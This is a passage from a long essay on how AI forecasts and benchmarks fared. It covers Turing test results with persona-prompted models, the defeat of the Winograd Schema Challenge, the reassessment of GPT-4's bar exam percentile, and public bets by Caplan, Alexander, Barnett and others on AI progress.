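| GPT-4o, plain | 16.7 | 25.4 | – |
| ELIZA | 18.3 | 27.4 | 16.8 |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73 percent of games overall. The evidence that LLaMa, Meta's model, equaled people is weaker. With the persona, it won 49 of 108 games among undergraduates, which is not significantly below half, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. Without the persona, both models beat Turing's 30 percent overall, at 36 and 38 percent, though neither reached 30 percent with the undergraduates.

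Turing's number is undemanding, since ELIZA, a script from the 1960s, came within three points of it, with 27.4 percent among the online workers. Jones and Bergen found that many judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, but nobody in 1950 had such expectations about how a chatbot behaves.

Jones and Bergen don't think the persona spoils the result. Any program needs instructions, they argue, and a model without any would fail by admitting that it was an AI. Turing's rules support this, since he expected the machine to pretend. But the successful player was a model with instructions from people who had already found out what worked. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the best. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* that the models can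 appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, had argued that chatbots were unlikely to pass, because their makers want them to be exceptionally correct and the test rewards the mistakes of average people. He added that somebody could train them otherwise. The results fit this quite well, since the models mostly failed when they had to guess how to seem ordinary and passed when someone told them how. Gonçalves had reached the opposite verdict in 2024, before any three-party success. In his view, Turing meant the game as a thought experiment, and machines that learn and can pass for people in conversation have already realised it. That criterion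 is far looser than the one Turing wrote down, because it makes the 70 percent and five minutes in Turing's forecast irrelevant.

Bergen says the result "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Jones and Bergen don't withdraw the pass, and their data give them good reasons for this new reading, even if it sounds like the AI effect so soon after machines passed. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games, and made small talk in 61 percent. GPT-4o, with its plain prompt, did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable at nearly everything else. A test on which those two tie doesn't measure intelligence in any useful sense, and that would be true even if GPT-4.5 had failed.

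In June 2026, The Week published Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026). By September, the headline of The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) called for a new benchmark. Many researchers had given up on the test long before any machine passed it, although the timing of that headline looks like moving the goalposts. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a research centre in Cambridge, the field had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years earlier.

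### How early or late the forecasts were

| Version of the test | First met | Turing: about 2000 | Kurzweil: by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools 30 percent of judges in five minutes | 2014, Goostman | 14 years late | 15 years early |
| Equals people over five minutes, with a persona | 2025, GPT-4.5 | 25 years late | 4 years early |
| Equals people over fifteen minutes, with a persona | By May 2026, GPT-5 | About 26 years late | At least 3 years early |
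| Loebner silver medal | Never; contest lapsed | No date possible | No date possible |
| Kurzweil–Kapor rules | Not yet | At least 26 years late | Open |

Turing was too optimistic under every version, though by different amounts. He may have missed by more than the table suggests, because he also said how big the computer would need to be, and nobody has shown that a program of that size can do what he predicted. His figure was 10⁹ bits, or about 125 megabytes. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which would take up about 400 times as much space even at one bit each.

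The version of the test matters much more for Kurzweil. A machine passed the loosest version fifteen years before 2029, but he has not yet won by his own standard. An early pass would win him the bet, which treats 2029 only as a deadline, but it would also mean that 2029 was too cautious as a best guess.

Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win. In October 2025 the 525 people answering Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, gave it an 85 percent chance. The evidence since then mostly supports him. Models still did well when Jones and Bergen tripled the time to fifteen minutes, and Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected 72,191 judgements across six kinds of task. The evidence also weakens Kapor's particular reason for doubt, because questions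 about human experiences were among the least effective ways to spot the machine in Jones and Bergen's games. But fifteen minutes with an online worker is a much easier test than two hours with a judge whom Kapor's side helped to choose. Judges who typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions did best, and two hours would give a determined judge plenty of time to try both.

### Sentences about a trophy and a suitcase

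Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, wanted a test that nobody could pass by bluffing. In 2010 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In Levesque's best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it is too large, and "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers the challenge's history.

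People answer without noticing a puzzle, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers, and Levesque expected that a machine would need such knowledge too. The pairing was meant to block shortcuts. For instance, a program that always picks the nearest noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. The writers also had to avoid sentences that a program could solve by knowing which words usually occur together. A sentence about a racing car that passes a school bus because it is going so fast would be unsuitable, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.

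Levesque thought a test using Winograd sentences would be easier to mark than the Turing test and harder to game. A program can't pass it by charming judges or hiding behind a persona. Kocijan and colleagues cite the Loebner contest and the Goostman chatbot as examples of what he wanted to avoid.

The only contest called the Winograd Schema Challenge took place in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 problems, which were drawn from ordinary texts and lacked the strict pairing of Winograd schemas. The best system answered 35 correctly, or 58 percent. If each problem had two possible answers, the best of six random guessers would do at least that well more than half the time.

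Scores then rose quickly. In 2018 a system reached 57.1 percent on the standard collection of 273 sentences, the first to beat chance on the whole set. In May 2019 Kocijan and co-workers reached 72.5 percent by giving a language model extra training on similar problems, and that November another team reached 90.1 percent. People score about 92 percent on most of these sentences, though one study found 86.5 percent.

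The paper that reported the 90.1 percent also introduced a harder replacement, WinoGrande. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 problems, and an algorithm then discarded those that simple statistical classifiers could solve. People scored 94 percent on it, and a system called UNICORN soon reached 91.2 percent. WinoGrande also had faults. One problem, about whether tables or tablecloths were square, gives away the answer by mentioning round tables and square tablecloths earlier in the sentence.

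### Whether the test's makers revised it fairly

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque build the challenge, co-wrote the *Defeat* paper, as did Gary Marcus. They could have disputed the result because some of the sentences were flawed, but the system also did well on the rest. Other researchers had found that a program could solve 37 of the 273 sentences through word association. The system's score of 90.1 percent means 246 correct answers, so even if it got all 37 of those right, it answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89 percent.

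Kocijan and colleagues accept that machines have largely overcome the challenge as Levesque stated it, but they blame the test and deny that this shows common sense. They say they were mistaken to assume that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to because people use it to do so. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), by researchers outside the group, reaches the same conclusion and compares the test's weakness with that of the Turing test.

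This revision is fair, and better than most, because Kocijan and colleagues let the result stand and admit that they had expected more from it. Some researchers had doubted the challenge before it was defeated. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had already learned this lesson from chess, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. That April Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it given the right resources. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the organisers whether they would be convinced if a system succeeded. Kocijan and colleagues report all three warnings and concede that the critics were right.

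Two results besides the score suggested that the models weren't using the knowledge Levesque had in mind. When another group changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to remove shortcuts, the models did much worse. Models that chose the right noun also often couldn't pick the right explanation for it from a list. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the first study covered only systems with special training for the task. The results show that a high score was possible without much common sense, but because they concern models from around 2020, they can't show that later models lack it.

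The paper is less convincing about what should come next. It expresses doubt that any collection of short, simple questions can test common sense, and suggests larger tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People now use language models for both every day, but the paper sets no pass mark for either, so it is unclear whether this counts as success. Asking for explanations was considered for the original challenge but rejected because there was no clear way to mark them, and the new proposals have the same problem.

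They are admirably honest about the failure of their own test, but they simplify the earlier history a little. They write that people never believed chess, checkers and Go were essential to building an intelligent machine, whereas the Winograd challenge aimed at something nearly everyone can do. This overlooks how much Newell, Shaw and Simon expected from chess in 1958.

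## Exams: GPT-4 and the bar, and Bryan Caplan's bet on his own midterms

Exams written for people avoid some of the problems of the Turing test and the Winograd sentences. They have a pass mark, thousands of people have taken them, and the people who wrote them weren't thinking about computers. For a while in 2023, exam results were among the most widely quoted evidence of how fast AI was improving. Newer models have since surpassed those results, earning top grades in law school finals and solving physics problems that would take an expert most of a day, but people still argue about what the first results showed.

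### The bar exam percentile

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". Most American law graduates have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, with 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 out of 200 on the essays. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at or near 270. OpenAI put the previous model, GPT-3.5, at about the 10th percentile.

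The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its bar exam percentile, though it explained how it calculated percentiles for most other exams. Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, found a likely origin. The researchers who ran the test for OpenAI mentioned in a footnote that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from "a recent exam administration". Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

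GPT-4 ranks higher against February candidates than against July ones, because most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median February score on the Illinois charts was about 264, below the usual pass mark, while the July median was about 282. On the July chart, GPT-4 drops to the 68th percentile.

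Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time, who average 287.6. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve and worked out its spread, the standard deviation σ, from the share who fail:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is how many standard deviations from the average the pass mark must lie for that share to fail. On his curve, 31 percent of first-time takers score below 270, which puts 270 about half a standard deviation below the average and makes σ roughly 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, so it beats 62 percent of first-time takers. To compare it only with those who passed, we remove the 31 percent who scored below 270:

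(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45 percent

The same method gives separate results for the two halves of the exam.

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

(Martínez's abstract says 48 rather than 45 for those who passed, which is the figure he lists elsewhere for a score of 300.)

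GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row. Suppose someone had predicted in 2022 that an AI would reach the top tenth on the bar exam within a year. That forecast is roughly true by the February chart but clearly false against first-time takers, whose top tenth starts at about 335 points. The choice of February need not have been meant to mislead, and OpenAI did not specify in its sentence which test takers it meant. But most readers would have pictured an ordinary group of law graduates, and OpenAI described its percentiles as conservative. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez, quoted in NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, says the right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time takers are the fair comparison for exam performance, and people who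 passed are the fair comparison for how GPT-4 measures up to a lawyer.

Martínez also checked the score by running the multiple-choice questions 50 times. GPT-4 got 75.6 percent right, almost exactly the 75.7 percent the original researchers reported. The essay score is less reliable. The graders were lawyers, but they had no official marking guide and no reported training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays they were grading. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose own marks are unknown.

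Even if the graders were far too lenient, a forecast that AI would pass the bar exam by 2023 came true. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 on the essays to reach 270, and about 96 percent of first-time takers score higher than 112 on the essays. Martínez's corrected percentiles still show large progress, from the 2nd percentile of first-time takers for GPT-3.5 to the 62nd for GPT-4.

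The prompt also affected GPT-4's score. It got 70.9 percent of the questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each one, and 79.5 percent when he told it more about the task and showed it worked examples. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on the multiple-choice half.

### Caplan's bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, started testing AI on exams in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan predicted a C−. He gave ChatGPT his latest midterm in labour economics and reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that it earned 31 points out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. He took this as a sign that enthusiasts were showing off only the best output.

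Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, thought a D was astonishing for a computer program and offered a bet. (Barnett wasn't always on the optimistic side, and had bet against fast progress elsewhere.) Caplan accepted. By his estimate, at least 95 percent of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and he saw no reason to expect better from AI. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, published the terms:

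1. By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett has picked. It may take each exam only once.
2. Caplan grades the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if at least five of the six get an A, and an A− counts.
3. The stake is $500, and Barnett pays his in advance.
4. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist whom both accept. That person can throw the exam out and substitute the next most recent one. If more than four exams go, the bet is off.

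A sceptic who grades the machine's answers himself could easily make the standard stricter without admitting it, for instance by deducting a few more points per answer. The appeal to Tabarrok guards against this, because Caplan had set out to test Tabarrok's optimism.

GPT-4 arrived about nine weeks after Caplan gave ChatGPT a D. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett tried to imitate Caplan's strict marking and still gave GPT-4 a 66. One of Caplan's readers ran the exam again for Caplan to grade, and he gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. GPT-4's answers differed between the two runs. One question asks whether a selfish person should become keener on education after learning that students have trouble borrowing money. GPT-4 got 10 out of 10 from Barnett for a correct answer, but 4 from Caplan for an incorrect one. With only one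 attempt at each exam, this kind of luck could affect the bet, and Barnett said he wasn't yet sure GPT-4 was good enough to win it.

Caplan was more impressed. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He would have expected a C that year, a B three years later, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He would not concede the bet, though, because he still saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck.

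We can work out roughly how far he had moved. If each exam is equally likely to get an A or a B, there are 64 possible sets of six grades, and seven of them contain at least five A's. That gives Barnett a chance of 7/64, or about 11 percent. For Barnett to have the 85 to 90 percent that Caplan now allowed him, the AI would need to get an A about nine times out of ten:

0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

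This treats the exams as independent, which isn't quite true. Still, one new model had raised Caplan's estimate for each exam from about 50% to about 90%.

Caplan did consider the excuse that GPT-4 might already have seen the questions and his answers, which he had posted online in January. Friends told him that its training data was too old for that. He then gave GPT-4 the first midterm from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) reported on 3 April that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. He called GPT-4 "the real deal" and quoted the story of doubting Thomas, who believed only after he had touched the wounds.

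Caplan is a good example of a pessimist who kept to his stated criterion. He said he had been wrong about the technology, though he could have said that an A in labour economics never meant much, since he has long argued that schools teach few of the skills people use at work. He refused to concede the bet, but that didn't make its terms stricter. They call for six exams, and GPT-4 had taken only one of them, plus one from a new course.

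The bet appears to be still open, with the deadline more than two years away. Barnett picks the AI, so waiting can only help him. In early 2025, a market listed alongside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave Caplan a 7 percent chance of winning. Barnett credited Caplan in 2023 with 24 wins in a row. Anyone who judges forecasters only by their settled bets will keep seeing a perfect record for years after Caplan decided that he would probably lose. Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) has the same weakness, because the answer depends on when he announces a loss as well as on when he turns out to be wrong.

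### Whether exams for people work on machines

Caplan's worry about his blog post was test contamination, where a model's training data contains a test's questions or answers, so the model can score well from memory. His new exam is decent evidence against this, and the first exam provides some too. Two of the first exam's eight questions asked what a particular author had said, and GPT-4 got full marks on both. Without them, it scored 53 out of 80, or 66 percent, which is still an A on Caplan's scale.

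Contamination can explain a high score on an old exam, but we can test for it by writing new questions. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working in the company's coding agent Codex, got 98 percent of the final answers right for under $3 a problem. It could search the literature and run calculations, as a physicist could, but it couldn't have memorised the answers because they were unpublished.

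A related objection, that GPT-4 could rely on broad recall, applies even when the questions are new. Martínez points out that people take the bar exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. A student who can answer 200 law questions from memory has probably also learned to think about law, but a machine that remembers far more might earn many of the same points with less thinking.

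If that is right, a machine's results should depend heavily on how much an exam rewards recall, and in early 2023 they did vary widely. The University of Melbourne's *ChatGPT aces Test of Understanding in College Economics* reports that ChatGPT reached the 91st percentile in microeconomics and the 99th in macroeconomics on a standardised test. Caplan gave ChatGPT a D. Steve Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, gave it zero out of 90 on questions from his recent finals. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that GPT-4 scored four, within weeks of its top mark in Caplan's new course. A forecast that AI would pass a college economics exam by April 2023 would have been true or false depending on which professor set the exam.

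The remaining complaint is that exams don't show whether anyone can do a job. The Uniform Bar Exam covers general legal principles rather than the law of any one state, and clients don't pay lawyers to answer multiple-choice questions. One reader of Caplan's announcement made this objection to the bet, saying that passing exams "is not an economically useful function". Calling that moving the goalposts would be unfair, because the reader expected AI to become extremely useful and doubted that anyone would bother to build it for exams.

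Hernández-Orallo in 2016 and Chollet in 2019 were among the researchers who argued that tests made for people may not work on machines. Martínez cites further work from 2020 and 2021 on how hard it is to compare machines with people. So the objection wasn't invented to explain away GPT-4. But a critic who first raised it in March 2023 can't claim credit for this earlier work, and would have to show that they already held the same view when machines were still failing.

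But we accept these exams as evidence about people. States license lawyers partly on their bar exam scores, and it seems arbitrary to treat a 298 as proof of competence in a graduate but as no proof at all in a machine. Martínez is at least consistent, since he also doubts that the exam measures lawyers well.

Exam scores are useful for judging people because they tend to correlate with abilities that the exam doesn't test. The same may not be true of machines, and GPT-4's results gave reason for doubt. By OpenAI's figures, it gained 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but none on the writing section of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. In English literature, it placed between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an exam for high-school students. A person in the top tenth on an exam that is half essays would rarely do so badly. Part of the mismatch came from the February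 comparison, though. Martínez's estimate for the bar essays, the 42nd percentile, is much closer to GPT-4's other writing results. The reply therefore works well for whatever the exam tests directly, but a machine's ability to do the rest of a lawyer's work has to be tested separately.

### Law finals and Humanity's Last Exam

Law schools have kept testing newer models. At the University of Maryland, Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 take their final exams in spring 2025 and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from A+ to B, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that they repeated the experiment a year later with GPT-5.5, which did no better and perhaps slightly worse. The professors call this an apparent plateau. It is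 a real finding about those exams, because the B's left room for improvement. But a model can't show further progress on an exam where it already gets an A+, the top grade, and the professors had not yet tested the models released since.

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because earlier exams had stopped distinguishing one model from the next. It appeared in early 2025 and has 2,500 very hard questions at graduate level. Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* describes it as an attempt to set a higher bar after models had mastered the earlier benchmarks. Its makers discarded questions that the leading models of the time could already answer. This guaranteed low scores at the start, so those scores are weaker evidence of AI's limits than low scores on an ordinary exam would be.

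Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* lists the leading results in early 2025 as 13 and 26.6 percent. The higher score came from OpenAI's deep research, which could search the web, so part of the gap reflects what each system was allowed to use. The Manifold question has rules meant to settle this in advance. They allow unlimited computing power but prohibit human help, outside assistance and the use of existing sets of solutions. Octagon AI reports that scores have risen sharply since early 2025.

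Writing a harder exam doesn't move the goalposts unless someone uses it to deny that machines passed the old one. "Humanity's Last Exam" stated at the outset that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a machine could do research on its own or had general intelligence. Anyone who repeats this when a model gets nearly everything right will be applying the original standard.

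## Two bets settled before their terms were met

Bryan Caplan expects to lose his bet on the midterms, but he has refused to concede until an AI meets the terms. Two other bettors settled before their terms were met. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that AI image generators would learn to draw what people described, and three months later he announced that he had won. Matthew Barnett, Caplan's opponent, took the pessimistic side of another bet that year and conceded it almost three years before the deadline. Alexander eventually won and Barnett eventually lost, but people use bets like these to judge how fast AI is improving, and by settling early both men made it look faster than it was.

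### Five pictures

In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 made beautiful images but often muddled the parts of a scene. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, he got the shapes and colours in the wrong arrangement. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the way a description specifies. Alexander expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that the program lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as building general intelligence.

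They agreed on a bet, and Alexander later gave its full terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post on his blog. On 1 June 2025 he would choose the best image model that either of them could get access to, and give it five prompts:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. In oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat.
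3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. As pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the five prompts each produced at least one image with the scene "correct in every particular". If the two men disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

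This rule was strict about each picture but lenient about the model. If a model draws each picture correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

For p = 1/15 this comes to about 50 percent. A model with an even chance on each prompt also has an even chance of passing at least three of the five. So a model that got 14 of every 15 pictures wrong could still have won Alexander the bet about half the time.

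In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained his confidence. Gary Marcus had published questions that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 answered absurdly. Alexander gave nine of them to a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. He complained that after each success, sceptics found slightly harder tasks and said these were the ones that required true intelligence. But he admitted that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, because somebody could fix every fault that people pointed out in the old chatbot ELIZA and it would still have nothing like human intelligence.

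### Victory after three months

In September 2022 Alexander got people with access to newer models to run his prompts. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he judged that Google's Imagen got three of the five right (the cat, the llama and the basketball). Google had announced Imagen in May, so he concluded that AI could probably have passed before he made the bet.

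Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander replaced every person in the prompts with a robot. This may have made some prompts easier, such as the one asking for a cat in a top hat. A model trained on many pictures of men in top hats will tend to put the hat on the man. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that robots rarely wear top hats, so Imagen might have put the hat on the cat for that reason rather than because it followed the sentence. The farmer prompt probably became harder, since robots are seldom farmers, and Alexander said he was prepared to be lenient on it because Imagen's robot wore a little hat. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, failing it on the same prompt because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral rather than inside it.

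Alexander's readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate the output of AI models, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat. Only five accepted the best llama, because the others weren't convinced that a globe near the animal's rump was a bell on its tail. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Separately, twenty raters slightly preferred DALL-E 2's robot farmers to the ones from Imagen that Alexander had accepted. The company's staff called themselves AI optimists and expected later models to manage all five prompts soon, but concluded that "the bet should remain on".

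In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245*, Alexander retracted his claim, apologised to Vitor and added the episode to his public list of mistakes. He had loosened the criterion, probably without meaning to. He knew what each picture was supposed to show, which makes it easy to see a robot with a hat as a farmer. When Surge AI showed the same picture to people who didn't know the prompt, none mentioned a farmer or a cathedral, and one described a robot with a basketball in one hand and a sword in the other.

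When Surge AI repeated the test in January 2024, DALL-E 3 passed two prompts and Midjourney, another image generator, passed none. Prediction market users had put the chance of a pass by the end of 2023 at 62 percent, and some were furious with the company's head, Edwin Chen. Around December 2024, the optimists disagreed about the score of Google's newer model, Imagen 3. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gives it four out of five, while Alexander, grading pictures from the same month, counted three because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Three would have been enough, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it and decided to let the bet run.

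On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five prompts right at the first attempt, by Alexander's count, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern was a little generous in accepting the basketball as red, which he did because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but the model had four other passes and needed only three. Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which got some pictures right by coincidence.

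Vitor conceded too, but he objected that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander had written that they agreed to let robots stand in for people. But he accepted Vitor's complaint and apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

### What Marcus still disputed

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus congratulated Alexander on winning but rejected the suggestion in the opening sentence of Alexander's post that AI had mastered compositionality. He had asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

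Marcus wasn't moving the goalposts, because he had no part in the bet and had already told Alexander in June 2022 that the general problem mattered more than any particular prompt. Alexander didn't claim perfection, and ended his post with a prompt that GPT-4o got wrong, about a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. They agreed about most of the facts, and Marcus was right that "master" was too strong a word.

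He also worried about contamination, because the five prompts had been public for three years and companies could have trained their models on them. Alexander replied that GPT-4o did just as well on new prompts of about the same difficulty, and Marcus's own article gives this some support. Marcus reports that the model correctly drew a prompt outside the five, a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. The prompts it failed were also new, but they were much harder, with more figures and the wrong number of limbs or wheels. Those failures show that GPT-4o couldn't handle very complicated scenes, not that it had memorised the simple ones. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that the terms should have included a few unseen prompts of similar difficulty, which would have answered the worry with almost no extra effort.

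Vitor's forecast was false, but it is less clear whether his reason for making it was also wrong. GPT-4o may have something like an internal model of the world, or these pictures may not require one. He had also talked about "truly solving" the problem, and getting three out of five prompts right is a much lower standard, though he accepted it.

Marcus ended with his own forecast that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He said he had found half a dozen in less than an hour. But he didn't say how many failures in how much time would count as easy, so people may also disagree about whether this forecast came true.

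### The bet against short timelines

In the spring of 2022, a post on LessWrong, an online forum, put the chance that extremely dangerous AI systems were only three to seven years away at more than 30 percent. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who also studied trends in AI, replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as broadly capable as a person, and people with short timelines expect it soon. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by 1 January 2026. The last column shows the status of the milestones on that date.

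| Milestone | Threshold | Met by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | Over 80 percent in every subject | Depends on the reading: yes on average, not shown for every subject |
| Size of a training run | Over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Depends on the reading: no for operations, arguable for cost |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Over 90 percent without a calculator | Yes, unless the rule on contamination excludes the scores |
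| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80 percent of the competition-level problems, with one attempt each | Unclear, because it requires a published score |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal on unseen problems | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Robot that does the dishes | Loads, unloads and stacks them, with under 1 percent errors and in under 120 percent of a person's time | No |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, by Tesla's own figures | No |

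Tomás B., a forum member, took this bet for $500 a side. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a bet on the same seven milestones with a deadline of 1 January 2030, at three to one in their favour. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted, staking $1,500 against their $500. At those odds Barnett needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to break even, and he said at the time that he would probably lose, so losing that bet doesn't count as a failed forecast.

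The odds also make it hard to learn much from how few people accepted. Anyone who took the 2030 bet had to be at least 75 percent sure that two of the milestones would happen. Readers pointed out that a person could see a 30 percent chance of imminent danger without being nearly that sure of the milestones. Some added that $1,000 would be worth little to the winner if AGI arrived.

### Why Barnett conceded

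Google's Minerva model did surprisingly well on the MATH benchmark in mid-2022. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet, odds at which he would break even on average on both. By November he expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, without asking Besiroglu to do the same. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both men paid.

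Part of Barnett's reason was that he had underestimated AI. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he wrote that he used to think language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the answer. ChatGPT changed his mind. It also made him realise that he had underestimated GPT-3 because he had never been good at writing prompts for it.

He also decided that he had chosen weak milestones. Of the seven, only the robot still seemed as hard as he had thought. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and when he finally downloaded it he estimated that about 80 percent of the problems were routine. He now found the previous record of only 6.9 percent unsurprising, because it came from a version of the much older GPT-2. On MMLU a model could score 25 percent by guessing, and on APPS a program could pass all the tests without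 being correct. The amount of computing used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months, and seven more doublings before the deadline would multiply it by 128.

Barnett wrote that he had mainly learned from Minerva how easy MATH was, rather than how good language models were at mathematics. Although this sounds just like the AI effect, he had looked at the problems, and anyone could have found the same faults in them before a machine did well. He also blamed himself for not checking and let the bet count against him. He may have judged some of the milestones too harshly. One reader noted that ordinary people average about 35 percent on MMLU and experts about 90, so 80 percent in every subject is not a low standard.

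Another reader argued that Barnett, having conceded, should accept that AGI was only a few years away. Barnett replied that this depended on the definition of AGI. Over two years, he said, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He had written in 2022, when he made the bet, that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy, so he didn't invent this distinction to soften his defeat.

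### Counting the milestones

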